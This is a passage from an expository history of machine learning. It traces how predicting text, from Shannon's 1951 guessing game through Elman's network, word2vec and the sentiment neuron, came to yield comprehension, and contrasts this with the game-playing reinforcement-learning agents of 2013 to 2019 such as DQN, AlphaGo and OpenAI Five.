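# How language comprehension emerged from text prediction, and how it changed beliefs about the route to general AI

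## Why predicting text might require understanding it (1951 to 2012)

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first trained the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to predict the text in huge collections of writing. The trained models turned out to be able to answer questions about documents, work out what a pronoun refers to and follow written instructions. Many AI researchers of the 2010s had expected such general abilities to come chiefly from systems that learned by trial and error in games, and the success of text prediction changed their view of how general AI would arrive. The idea that prediction might require understanding is much older than these models and grew out of a 1951 experiment with letters.

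### Basic terms

Current models predict tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Older work predicted letters or whole words, and the same mathematics covers all of them. The probability of a whole text breaks down exactly into predictions of single tokens:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

The vertical bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability. It implies that a perfect next-token predictor also gives the exact probability of any whole passage, including a question followed by its answer.

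The usual score for a language model is its prediction loss. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 5 bits for 1/32. The model's overall loss is the average per token or per character, and lower is better. Perplexity is two raised to the loss in bits per token. A loss of 3 bits per token means a perplexity of 8, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely options.

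Nearly all current language models are neural networks, programs whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the prediction loss on a large body of general text, before any training for a particular task. A base model has only been pretrained. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of a particular task or behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and actions that lead to reward become more likely.

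### Three senses of comprehension

People who disagree about whether a language model comprehends text often mean different things by "comprehend". For example, a short story might say that Anna puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room, and that Ben then moves the key to a shelf.

Comprehension as behaviour means correctly answering questions about such a text, for instance where the key is now and where Anna will look for it. Comprehension as representation means that some part of the system's internal activity stands for the situation in the story, changes when Ben moves the key, and helps produce the answers. Comprehension as grasp of meaning, which is what philosophers usually have in mind, means that the word "key" in the system's output is really about keys. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is about this third sense.

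A system can have some of these without the others. An enormous table of stored answers would produce the right behaviour without representing the story, and a philosopher can accept that a system has both the behaviour and the representation but still deny that it grasps the meaning.

### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, set out in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) to measure how predictable English is. He had tables of how often single letters, pairs and triples occur, but none for longer sequences. He therefore used people to measure predictability, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics.

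The subject guessed the first letter of an unfamiliar passage. Shannon said whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, gave the correct letter. They continued this way through the text, with the part already revealed written out for the subject to see. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

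Shannon then tied prediction to compression. He replaced each correctly guessed letter in a text with a dash and kept only the letters that were guessed wrong. An identical twin of the guesser could restore the full text from this version, because the twin would make the same guesses at the same places. A dash would mean the guess was right, and the remaining letters would replace the wrong guesses. Better guesses leave less to transmit, so a good predictor is also a good compressor.

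In a second version, the subject kept guessing until they got the right letter, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Out of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess and 8 took two. In a larger experiment, a subject who could see the preceding 100 letters guessed correctly on the first try 80 times in 100. Shannon used such counts to derive limits on the entropy of English, which is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the upper limit is −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. This is the average number of bits per letter needed to send the guess numbers, and it is an upper limit because the twin can rebuild the text from them. The lower limit, Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i, is the entropy of the most predictable language that could have produced the same counts.

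With 100 letters of context, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 bits for a guesser who knew no English and chose evenly among 26 letters and the space. Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error, but later work supports his estimate. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played the same game with four openly available language models and got values within his limits at 100 characters. On ordinary web text, the loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters of context, so something written pages earlier still helps to predict the next word. That alone does not establish comprehension, because a repeated name or a steady topic would also help.

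### Perfect prediction and the Turing test

Shannon wrote about the statistics of English and made no claim about machine intelligence. Matthew Mahoney, then at the Florida Institute of Technology, connected text compression to machine intelligence in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). He compared compression with Alan Turing's imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Mahoney argued that achieving the best possible compression of text is harder than winning this game.

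He gave the central step most plainly in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, an essay of 2006 that he later revised. Suppose a machine can compute the true probability P of any string of English, as people actually write it. For any question q and any answer a, it can then compute

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

which is the probability that a person who is asked q will reply a. If the machine draws its replies from this distribution, they are statistically the same as a person's, and the judge has nothing to go on. By the chain rule, a perfect next-token predictor has P for every string. So a perfect predictor passes the test. The knowledge that fills the gap in "Roses are ___" is, in Mahoney's example, the same knowledge that answers the question "What are roses?"

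Compression is harder than the imitation game because a machine can win the game with the wrong probabilities. It can give the most likely reply every time, even though people's replies would vary, and a judge who cannot predict human replies exactly will miss errors. In compression, any departure from the true probabilities makes the average code longer. Mahoney's argument assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one probability distribution, P, and that the judge notices departures from it. He pointed out that dropping either assumption only makes the game easier for the machine to win.

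The argument seems sound, but it treats comprehension as behaviour and leaves open how the machine arrives at its probabilities. A perfect predictor would also reproduce human mistakes as often as people make them, because it predicts what people write. Mahoney left open whether a system could learn P from text alone. People learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, but he thought words could convey any knowledge that a verbal test can examine.

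In 1999 the goal was far off. The best of the seven compression programs Mahoney tried needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland*, compared with the human upper limit of 1.3. He also scrambled a novel in stages, by swapping letters within words, then words, then phrases. The scrambling hurt the better compressors more, which suggests that they already got some of their advantage from word order and sentence structure.

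The Hutter Prize turned the idea into a contest. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, had proved in 2000 that a reward-seeking agent in an unknown computable environment does best by assuming that the environment is run by the shortest program consistent with its observations. Finding that program is a compression problem, and no computer can solve it in general. The prize he funded pays entrants for compressing a fixed sample of English Wikipedia, now one gigabyte. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so entrants gain nothing by storing the text inside it.

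Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on its GPT language models, later made the argument without mathematics. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), he described a reader on the last page of a mystery novel, where the detective is about to name the criminal and the next word is the name. He argued that a system that predicts this word well, perhaps narrowing it down to two or three candidates, must have understood something significant about the novel. He added that understanding is a nebulous concept, but anyone can measure how well a network predicts the next word and work to improve it.

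The example is good because the neighbouring words do not contain the answer. But it is weaker than it sounds, because mystery writers follow conventions. For instance, the obvious suspect early in the book is seldom guilty. A system that had learned such conventions could narrow a dozen names to three without following the plot, and would need the clues only to choose among those three.

### What early networks learned from prediction

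No perfect predictor exists, so it matters what an imperfect one learns. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman had studied a very small example nine years before Mahoney's paper, in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words, and joined them into one unbroken stream. He coded each word as a row of 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 in an arbitrary place, so the code for "cat" was no more like the code for "dog" than like the code for "smash". His network read the stream one word at a time and learned to predict the next word. Its middle layer of 150 units received each new word together with a copy of its own previous state, which gave the network a memory.

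After six passes through the stream, Elman recorded the activity of the middle layer for every word and grouped the words by how similar their activity was. They fell into nouns and verbs. The verbs divided by whether they took an object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate, then into humans, animals, foods and breakable things. Nobody had given the network these categories, but words of the same kind appear in similar contexts, so a network that treats them alike predicts better. Elman had averaged each word's activity over all its contexts, which can produce such clusters artificially, so he repeated the analysis on all the individual occurrences. Every occurrence was grouped with others of the same word.

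He then replaced "man" throughout the text with a new word, "zog", and ran the text through the network without further training. The network's activity for "zog" had the same position relative to the other words as its activity for "man" had. The network had never learned anything about "zog", so that position must have come almost entirely from the surrounding words.

Elman's result is early evidence that prediction alone can produce comprehension as representation, in a rudimentary form. The network represented what kind of thing a plate is, but it did not have to represent a particular woman smashing a particular plate, because nothing later in the stream depended on that event. Elman had also built the categories into his sentence generator, which used 15 templates. He was careful about comprehension in the philosophical sense too, noting that the network had no information to connect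 its categories to the real world and repeating his colleague Jay McClelland's joke that the task was like trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

Two decades later, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with 4.9 million parameters to predict real text one character at a time. It reached 1.60 bits per character on Wikipedia, slightly worse than the 1.51 of PAQ, a compressor that combined many hand-chosen models. Both figures are for an 86-character alphabet, so they can't be compared directly with Shannon's. The network rarely produced non-words, and it closed parentheses it had opened 30 characters earlier. Its text was mostly grammatical but meaningless. Given "The meaning of life is", it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and soon became incoherent.

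Sutskever and colleagues cited Hutter's claim that compressing text to the limit requires an understanding "equivalent to intelligence", but called the point speculative. They also recognized why their own network was nowhere near that limit. A model can predict text fairly well from vocabulary, syntax and shallow associations, such as that "milk" often appears soon after "cow". They wrote that past a certain point, further improvement must come from a deeper understanding of the text.

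### How little comprehension lowers the loss

Simple arithmetic shows how far away that point may be. Suppose that comprehension matters for 1 token in 100, and that for such a token it cuts the cost from 5 bits to 1. The model used to give the right token a probability of 1/32 and now gives it 1/2, which is a very large change in what the model can do. The average loss falls by

0.01 × (5 − 1) = 0.04 bits per token.

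If the loss was 4 bits, it is now 3.96, and the perplexity has fallen from 16 to about 15.6. The model could have achieved the same gain through slightly better spelling, grammar and stock phrases, by raising the probability it gave each of the other 99 tokens by about 3% of its value.

Simple statistics can greatly improve prediction. By Shannon's estimates, a predictor that uses only how often each English word occurs, and ignores word order, gets down to 2.14 bits per letter. That is between 63% and 76% of the way from treating every character as equally likely to the limits he found with 100 letters of context.

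The same calculation counts against the Hutter Prize as a route to comprehension. A gigabyte of text holds 200 to 250 million tokens, so saving 0.04 bits on each saves about one megabyte. The prize adds the program's size to that of the compressed text, so all the machinery of comprehension would have to take up less than that megabyte to reduce the total. The 2011 network, which comprehended nothing, would take up nearly ten megabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues more generally that counting model size rules out the large models with which AI has improved. By its account, the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, although its Wikipedia samples became common test data.

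Training lowers the average loss, so one would expect a network to learn first whatever improves its predictions on many tokens, and a small network may use up its capacity on that. Comprehension also depends on simpler skills, since a network cannot keep track of who moved the key before it has learned something about words and sentences. And if only 1 token in 100 depends on comprehension, a million tokens of text contain 10,000 useful examples, spread over every kind of thing there is to comprehend. This suggests that comprehension would appear late in training and would need large models and a great deal of text. The argument is based on what training rewards, and it gives no size at which comprehension should appear. The measured scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and data, came only in 2020.

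Later studies of training fit this picture. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models at different stages of training. The models' predictions first tracked how common each word is, then which word tends to follow the previous one, then longer sequences of up to five words, the longest the study measured. Word frequency, short sequences and similarity of meaning to the context together accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that the models gave to words. The models could still have some comprehension, because an ability that matters for 1 token in 100, as in the arithmetic above, could fall within the remaining 2%. The test words also came from single sentences, which leave little to comprehend. Scheibner and colleagues saw a similar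 order in one model, which learned to use nearby text quickly and distant text much more slowly.

If comprehension contributes so little to the average, then a good average is weak evidence of comprehension. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token of ordinary web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 also beat every participant. Part of the gap arose because tokens are awkward for people to guess, and it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Still, people write far more coherently than small models that predict text better than they do. Mahoney had believed that a program able to predict text as well as a human would have solved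 the problem of building a language model. Small networks passed that mark while still lacking much of comprehension, because their knowledge of word frequencies and rare names could make up for their mistakes about meaning.

The same dilution affects work on long documents. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared models built for very long inputs with Llama 2, which is limited to about 4,000 tokens. Llama 2 had a comparable perplexity, and the long-input models' perplexity did not match their results on most tests of question answering and summarising. One remedy is to score only the tokens for which distant context matters. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes a method in which a reference model processes the text twice, once with the full context and once with only a nearby stretch.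 The score covers only tokens that the full context makes clearly easier to predict, excluding any that remain hard. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity on these tokens does track performance on long-document tasks. The survey also cites work in which ordinary perplexity was an adequate guide when all the models compared were variants of a single base model.

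The figure of 1 token in 100 is an assumption, and it may be too low. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the length of the context and found that in almost all settings more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict. That count includes improvements of any size, and other tokens became harder to predict, so it does not show how concentrated the gain is. But if comprehension helps a little with many tokens as well as a lot with a few, the training signal for it is stronger than the example assumes, and models could learn it sooner.

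In 2011 nobody could run the experiment at the necessary size. Sutskever and colleagues trained their network for five days on eight graphics processors, and thought it was arguably the largest and deepest yet trained. They ended the paper by speculating that brute force alone might do much better with a network of millions of units and billions of connections.

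## Games as the expected route to general AI (2013 to 2019)

While computers were not yet powerful enough for larger text networks, the best-known work on general AI used games. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which started in San Francisco at the end of 2015, led this work. Both used reinforcement learning to train agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe their surroundings and choose an action.

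### The case for games

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wanted a way to measure general competence. They thought a handful of test problems could not do this, because researchers can tune a method to a few problems without making it more general. They wanted tests that were varied, interesting and made by somebody else. Games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, met all three conditions, since other people had designed more than 500 of them for human players. The software that Bellemare and colleagues released turned each game into a reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent saw the screen, chose among 18 joystick actions, and received the change in score as its reward. The software could run a game at up to 6,000 frames per second, 100 times the normal speed, so an agent could get a lot of practice in little time.

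Another advantage of two-player games is self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself and needs no human teacher. The opponent is always about as strong as the agent, so each side wins about half the time, and the result of a game stays informative however good the agent becomes.

Researchers hoped that an agent that mastered enough different games would have learned something about solving problems in general. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind's David Silver (2016) described the company's goal as agents with human-like performance and generality that learn by trial and error, "solely from rewards or punishments". In the same month, OpenAI (2016) listed among its technical goals a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games, which it called "virtual mini-worlds".

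Besides games, OpenAI's 2016 list included a household robot and an agent that understands natural language. Comprehension still seemed remote. OpenAI saw no promising algorithms for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions, and it expected to need new ones. Sutskever, who had trained the text network of 2011, wrote the list with three others.

### DeepMind's Atari agent

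Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the first of the famous game agents at DeepMind. They called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network received the last four screens, in grey and at low resolution, and produced one number for each possible action. This number, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

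Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The training algorithm compared the two sides of the equation on recorded moves and adjusted the weights to bring the left side closer to the right. If a move earned points, its value rose, then the value of the move before it, and so on back through the game.

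The agent began with random moves and gradually shifted to the moves with the highest estimated value. It kept the most recent million frames of play in memory and trained on random samples from them, because consecutive screens are too similar to be good training data. Mnih and colleagues used the same network and settings for all seven games, except for a small timing change in Space Invaders. The agents' scores below are averages, and the human scores are medians after about two hours of practice.

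| Game | Random moves | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the expert at three games but was far behind at three others. Mnih and colleagues thought this was because those three games require strategies that extend over a long time.

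In 2015 DeepMind reported DQN's results on 49 games. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional player's level in over half of them (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015, *From Pixels to Actions*). In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Kumaran presented DQN as the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent". They imagined that such technology might one day let people ask Google's app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe, although DQN itself could not take sentences as input.

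The word "general" applied to the learning method. Silver wrote that DeepMind trained a separate DQN agent for each game, so the network that mastered Breakout had no training on Pong. DQN scored 0% of the human level on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to cross a room full of hazards before earning any points. Later agents did better, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that researchers tested their agents in quite different ways, so comparisons between papers from these years need some caution.

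### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Despite decades of work, Go programs before DeepMind's AlphaGo played only at amateur level. AlphaGo combined two networks with a search through possible continuations. The policy network proposed promising moves, and the value network estimated who would win from a given position. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional player. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one.

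AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions, and then improved through self-play. The first stage resembles language model training, with moves in place of words.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, dropped that stage and started with the rules and no human games. It chose its moves by searching ahead, then trained its network to predict the moves the search rated highest and the eventual winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Within 24 hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than the leading programs for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. This was strong evidence that a system can reach superhuman skill without human examples, at least where the rules are exact and a computer can simulate them perfectly. DeepMind again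 trained a separate network for each game.

### Gym and Universe

OpenAI tried to reduce the shortage of varied environments. In April 2016 it released Gym, a toolkit that gave reinforcement learning tasks a common interface so that researchers could compare algorithms on them. In December it released Universe, which extended the interface to almost any computer program. Agents received screen pixels as input and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse. The launch version had about a thousand environments, mostly simple browser games, along with 80 small web tasks such as clicking a specified button or replying to an email.

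In its launch post, *Universe* (2016), OpenAI wrote that existing agents began each new task from scratch and tried random actions over tens of millions of trials. AlphaGo could beat anyone at Go, but nobody could explain the rules of another board game to it and expect it to play. OpenAI hoped that by training on the wider variety of tasks in Universe, a single agent could learn to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which it thought would be a major step towards general intelligence. According to MIT Technology Review, Sutskever also saw Universe as a step towards agents that could apply what they learned in one setting to another.

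Jack Clark (2016) announced Universe for OpenAI in his newsletter, *Import AI*. He took the effort that had gone into it as a sign that AI's strategic battleground had shifted from static datasets to environments and computation. The models that later changed most researchers' minds about the route to general AI learned from a static dataset of text.

Universe also had a practical problem because someone had to define a reward for the agent in every environment. Only 100 of the 1,000 browser games had one at launch, and OpenAI had to build a separate neural network to read scores off the screen. In 2018 it replaced Universe with a collection of old console games.

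### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's largest game project was an agent for Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the team wanted a hard game that would test the limits of its algorithms. He went down a list of the most popular games until he found one with the right technical properties. Halfway through the project, OpenAI (2018) said it hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games".

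*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) described the final system, OpenAI Five. A network with 159 million parameters took in about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game and chose an action roughly 20,000 times per game. A separate copy of the network controlled each of the team's five heroes. The network played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older versions, so that it would not lose the ability to beat them.

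The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. In these methods, the network gives each action a probability, whereas DQN chose actions by comparing estimates of their value. After a stretch of play, training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO limits how far one update can move these probabilities, which keeps the learning stable.

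Most of the reward came from events during the game, such as kills and income, which OpenAI had chosen from its knowledge of Dota. When OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses in a simpler one-against-one version, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a lower level of skill.

In June 2018 OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota a day, using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. The main training run lasted ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or 7 × 10²² operations. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the agent bought items according to hand-written rules.

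OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if we exclude the 3,140 games that people abandoned, which were counted as wins. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it. These games are better evidence of robust skill than one win against champions, which could hide weaknesses that a creative opponent would find.

### What did not carry over

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Greg Brockman*, an interview recorded shortly before the match with OG, Brockman compared the Dota agents to insects. They moved through their own environment extremely well and coped with human opponents although they had trained only against themselves, but they could not learn calculus.

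Their skill did not carry over to other games either, and even new levels of the same game were hard. In 2018, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on 47 levels of the running and jumping game Sonic the Hedgehog, then let them practise on 11 new ones (*Gotta Learn Fast*). The earlier training roughly doubled PPO's score on the new levels, but people still scored more than twice as high.

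One reason is that the score in a game rewards only what helps in that game. A Breakout agent needs to link certain patterns of pixels to certain movements of the paddle, but a more general idea of a ball or a wall would not raise its score.

These agents also could not take instructions in words. DQN, AlphaGo, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five had no language input, and the reward fixed their goals. A player could ask a human teammate in one sentence to protect someone above all else, but to get OpenAI Five to do the same, an engineer would have had to write a new reward function and train the network further.

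### Sparse rewards on the web

A reward is sparse if an agent reaches it so rarely by chance that a learner starting from nothing gets almost no signal. Random play in Breakout earns about one point per game, which gave DQN something to learn from immediately. Ordinary computer tasks are much less forgiving. Suppose that a web task needs 10 correct clicks in a row, that the page offers 20 things to click each time, and that the reward comes only at the end. An agent that clicks at random succeeds with probability

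(1/20)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10¹³.

At 1,000 attempts per second, the first success would take more than 300 years on average. Until then, every attempt receives the same reward, so the agent cannot learn which attempts came closer. The odds can be worse on real pages. The flight-booking task in *Learning to Navigate the Web* had about 100 elements on the page, so the chance of getting ten clicks right at random would be 1 in 10²⁰.

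One solution is to reward the agent for every correct click and let it retry after a wrong one. It would then need about 20 tries for each click and 200 in total, but someone would have to write these rewards for every task. The other solution is to start with an agent that already knows something. Suppose it can read the instruction and the labels on the page, and therefore picks the right element half the time. It then gets all ten clicks right about once in 1,000 attempts (2¹⁰), which gives it successes to learn from through reinforcement learning.

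In the 2010s such prior knowledge usually came from human demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), Liu, Guu and colleagues trained an agent to imitate ten demonstrations of a task and then improved it by reinforcement learning. It succeeded 98% of the time when it had to tick up to 6 checkboxes and 0% of the time when it had to tick between 5 and 12. It tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because that click occurred in every demonstration while the boxes varied. Their own method, which explored only action sequences similar to the demonstrated ones, raised the success rate on the harder task from 0% to 84%. Some of these agents received their goal as an English sentence, but each learned one narrow kind of task from its own demonstrations.

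Andrej Karpathy had worked on the web tasks in Universe. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the field's focus on games a "misstep" that the early OpenAI had shared. He said he had been suspicious of games at the time because he wanted something that could do an accountant's work and did not see how games would lead there. But he thought his own web project had also come far too early. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds rewards too rarely to learn, however much computation it uses. Developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models, and Karpathy thinks the language model has to come first.

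This is hindsight from nine years later, but documents from the time support parts of it. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) objected that game environments lack the realism of tasks on the open web. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post for Universe that some browser tasks were hard to explore by trial and error. In both cases the researchers turned to human demonstrations, and neither text presented a language model as the missing part.

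Karpathy's two criticisms also have different grounds. Sparse reward explains why web agents failed, but it did not limit OpenAI Five, which had plenty of reward. The case against games as a route to general AI rests on the lack of transfer. That case is incomplete, because OpenAI retired Universe without training the single agent it had planned.

### LeCun's cake

Some prominent researchers disagreed with the emphasis on reinforcement learning at its height. In December 2016, the same week OpenAI launched Universe, Yann LeCun gave a keynote at NIPS, the main machine learning conference. LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, by which he meant learning to predict some parts of the data from other parts. Supervised learning, which uses examples that people have labelled, was the icing, and reinforcement learning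 was the cherry.

He based his argument on how much information each kind of training provides. He estimated that a reward gives a few bits occasionally, a label gives 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting something like the next frames of a video gives millions. Predicting text also provides far more information than a reward. The result of a Dota game provides at most 1 bit for about 20,000 actions, while a text of 20,000 tokens, at a loss of 4 bits per token, provides 80,000 bits. Even if only 1 token in 100 depends on comprehension, the text still contains 200 useful examples.

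The comparison is less favourable to LeCun where designers got more training signal out of play. OpenAI Five received rewards throughout the game, and AlphaZero learned from its own search at every position. Both methods needed a fast simulator and either a well-understood scoring system or exact rules, which few tasks outside games provide. Predicting text requires none of these, and text offers the variety that OpenAI wanted from Universe in one format, without a reward function for each subject. However, LeCun's main example was video, and his talk did not single out text as the way forward.

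### What the game years left behind

Many researchers, including those at OpenAI, had expected long games to require fundamentally new methods, such as agents that plan at several levels. OpenAI's Dota project showed that an existing algorithm, PPO, could handle such a game with enough computation. Brockman said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that even John Schulman, who had created PPO, had not thought it could do that. He described a typical OpenAI project as starting with a few people and a small-scale idea, then producing promising early results, then growing to a large team with much more computation. Dota was his example of the final stage, and he thought language modelling had reached the point where OpenAI should scale it up by 100 or 1,000 times.

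OpenAI also began using PPO to train language models on human judgements in 2019, and used it for the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need a model that assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model already does this if writing a token counts as an action, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token.

One small part of the Dota project trained an agent in the order that later became standard for language models, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Dota players often walk in front of their own side's soldiers to slow them down, which is called creep blocking. Brockman told Y Combinator that he had trained an agent to imitate recordings of expert players, and that it sometimes zigzagged back and forth with no soldiers behind it. He thought it had learned the players' actions but not their intent. A colleague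 then trained the same agent further by reinforcement learning, and it became better at creep blocking than anyone the team had seen.

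## The first signs that text prediction teaches meaning (2015 to 2018)

Greg Brockman told Y Combinator in November 2017 that an OpenAI network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had also learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and could do so as well as the best existing systems. In several projects between 2013 and 2018, researchers took something a network had learned by predicting text and used it for another task. At first they reused only numerical descriptions of single words, but by the end of 2018 they were reusing whole networks.

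Text prediction had a practical appeal because it could learn from unlabelled text, which was plentiful and almost free. Most language software learned a single job, such as sorting reviews or finding names, from hand-labelled examples, and many datasets had only a few thousand. Older systems relied on hand-written rules and parse trees, which are diagrams of a sentence's grammar. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman recalled that his Harvard professors had shown him this kind of language research, and that he had thought it would never scale to general AI.

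### Word vectors

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that represents each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. The better-known version learns by predicting a word's neighbours. Given the word "bank" in the sentence "She sat on the bank and watched the river rise", it learns to assign high probability to nearby words such as "sat" and "river". Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Elman's network had done much the same with 29 words and artificial sentences. Google published vectors for 3 million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of news.

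The vectors also captured some relations between words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Mikolov's team wrote nearly 20,000 analogy questions of this kind, and their best model answered about two thirds of them correctly. The result is a little weaker than it sounds, because the scoring excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. Without that rule, the closest word is often "king" itself.

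To use the vectors for a task, researchers put them in the first layer of a new network and trained it on labelled examples. In 2014, Yoon Kim tested this on sentences from film reviews, and his network classified 76.1% correctly when it started with random vectors and 81.0% when it started with vectors from word2vec. But the network still had to learn from the labels how words combine into a statement. Each word also had only one vector, so "bank" had the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank".

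### Moving a whole network

In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, also at Google, transferred much more by reusing all of a network's weights. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and learns what to keep in its memory and what to overwrite. They trained it first on unlabelled text and then on the labelled task.

"Semi-supervised Sequence Learning" (2015) tested two kinds of pretraining. In next-word prediction, the network reads "She sat on the bank and watched the" and should give a high probability to "river". In the other, the network reads a whole passage and then reproduces it from memory. The main test used film reviews from the website IMDB, 25,000 of them labelled for training and another 50,000 without labels. An LSTM trained only on the labelled reviews misclassified 13.5% of the test reviews, and starting with word2vec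 vectors reduced this to 10.0%. Pretraining by next-word prediction reduced it to 7.6%, and pretraining by reproduction to 7.2%.

So pretraining nearly halved the errors, although prediction was not yet clearly the best way to pretrain. The network had also pretrained on the same kind of text as the test, which makes the result weaker evidence of general knowledge of language. Dai and Le had some evidence of wider transfer, since pretraining on Amazon reviews raised accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews from 79.7% to 83.3%.

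### The sentiment neuron

At OpenAI, Alec Radford was trying to build a model that could generate language. He first trained one on 2 billion Reddit comments, but it failed, according to Steven Levy's 2023 history of the company in Wired, *What OpenAI Really Wants*. Because computing power was limited, he then chose a narrower subject. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes of text, to predict each byte (one character in ordinary English) from the ones before it. They wanted to know whether such a low-level task could teach the network anything as abstract as the writer's opinion.

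The network was a variant of the LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units and about as many weights as there were reviews. Training made one pass through the data and took a month on four graphics processors. The final loss was 1.12 bits per byte.

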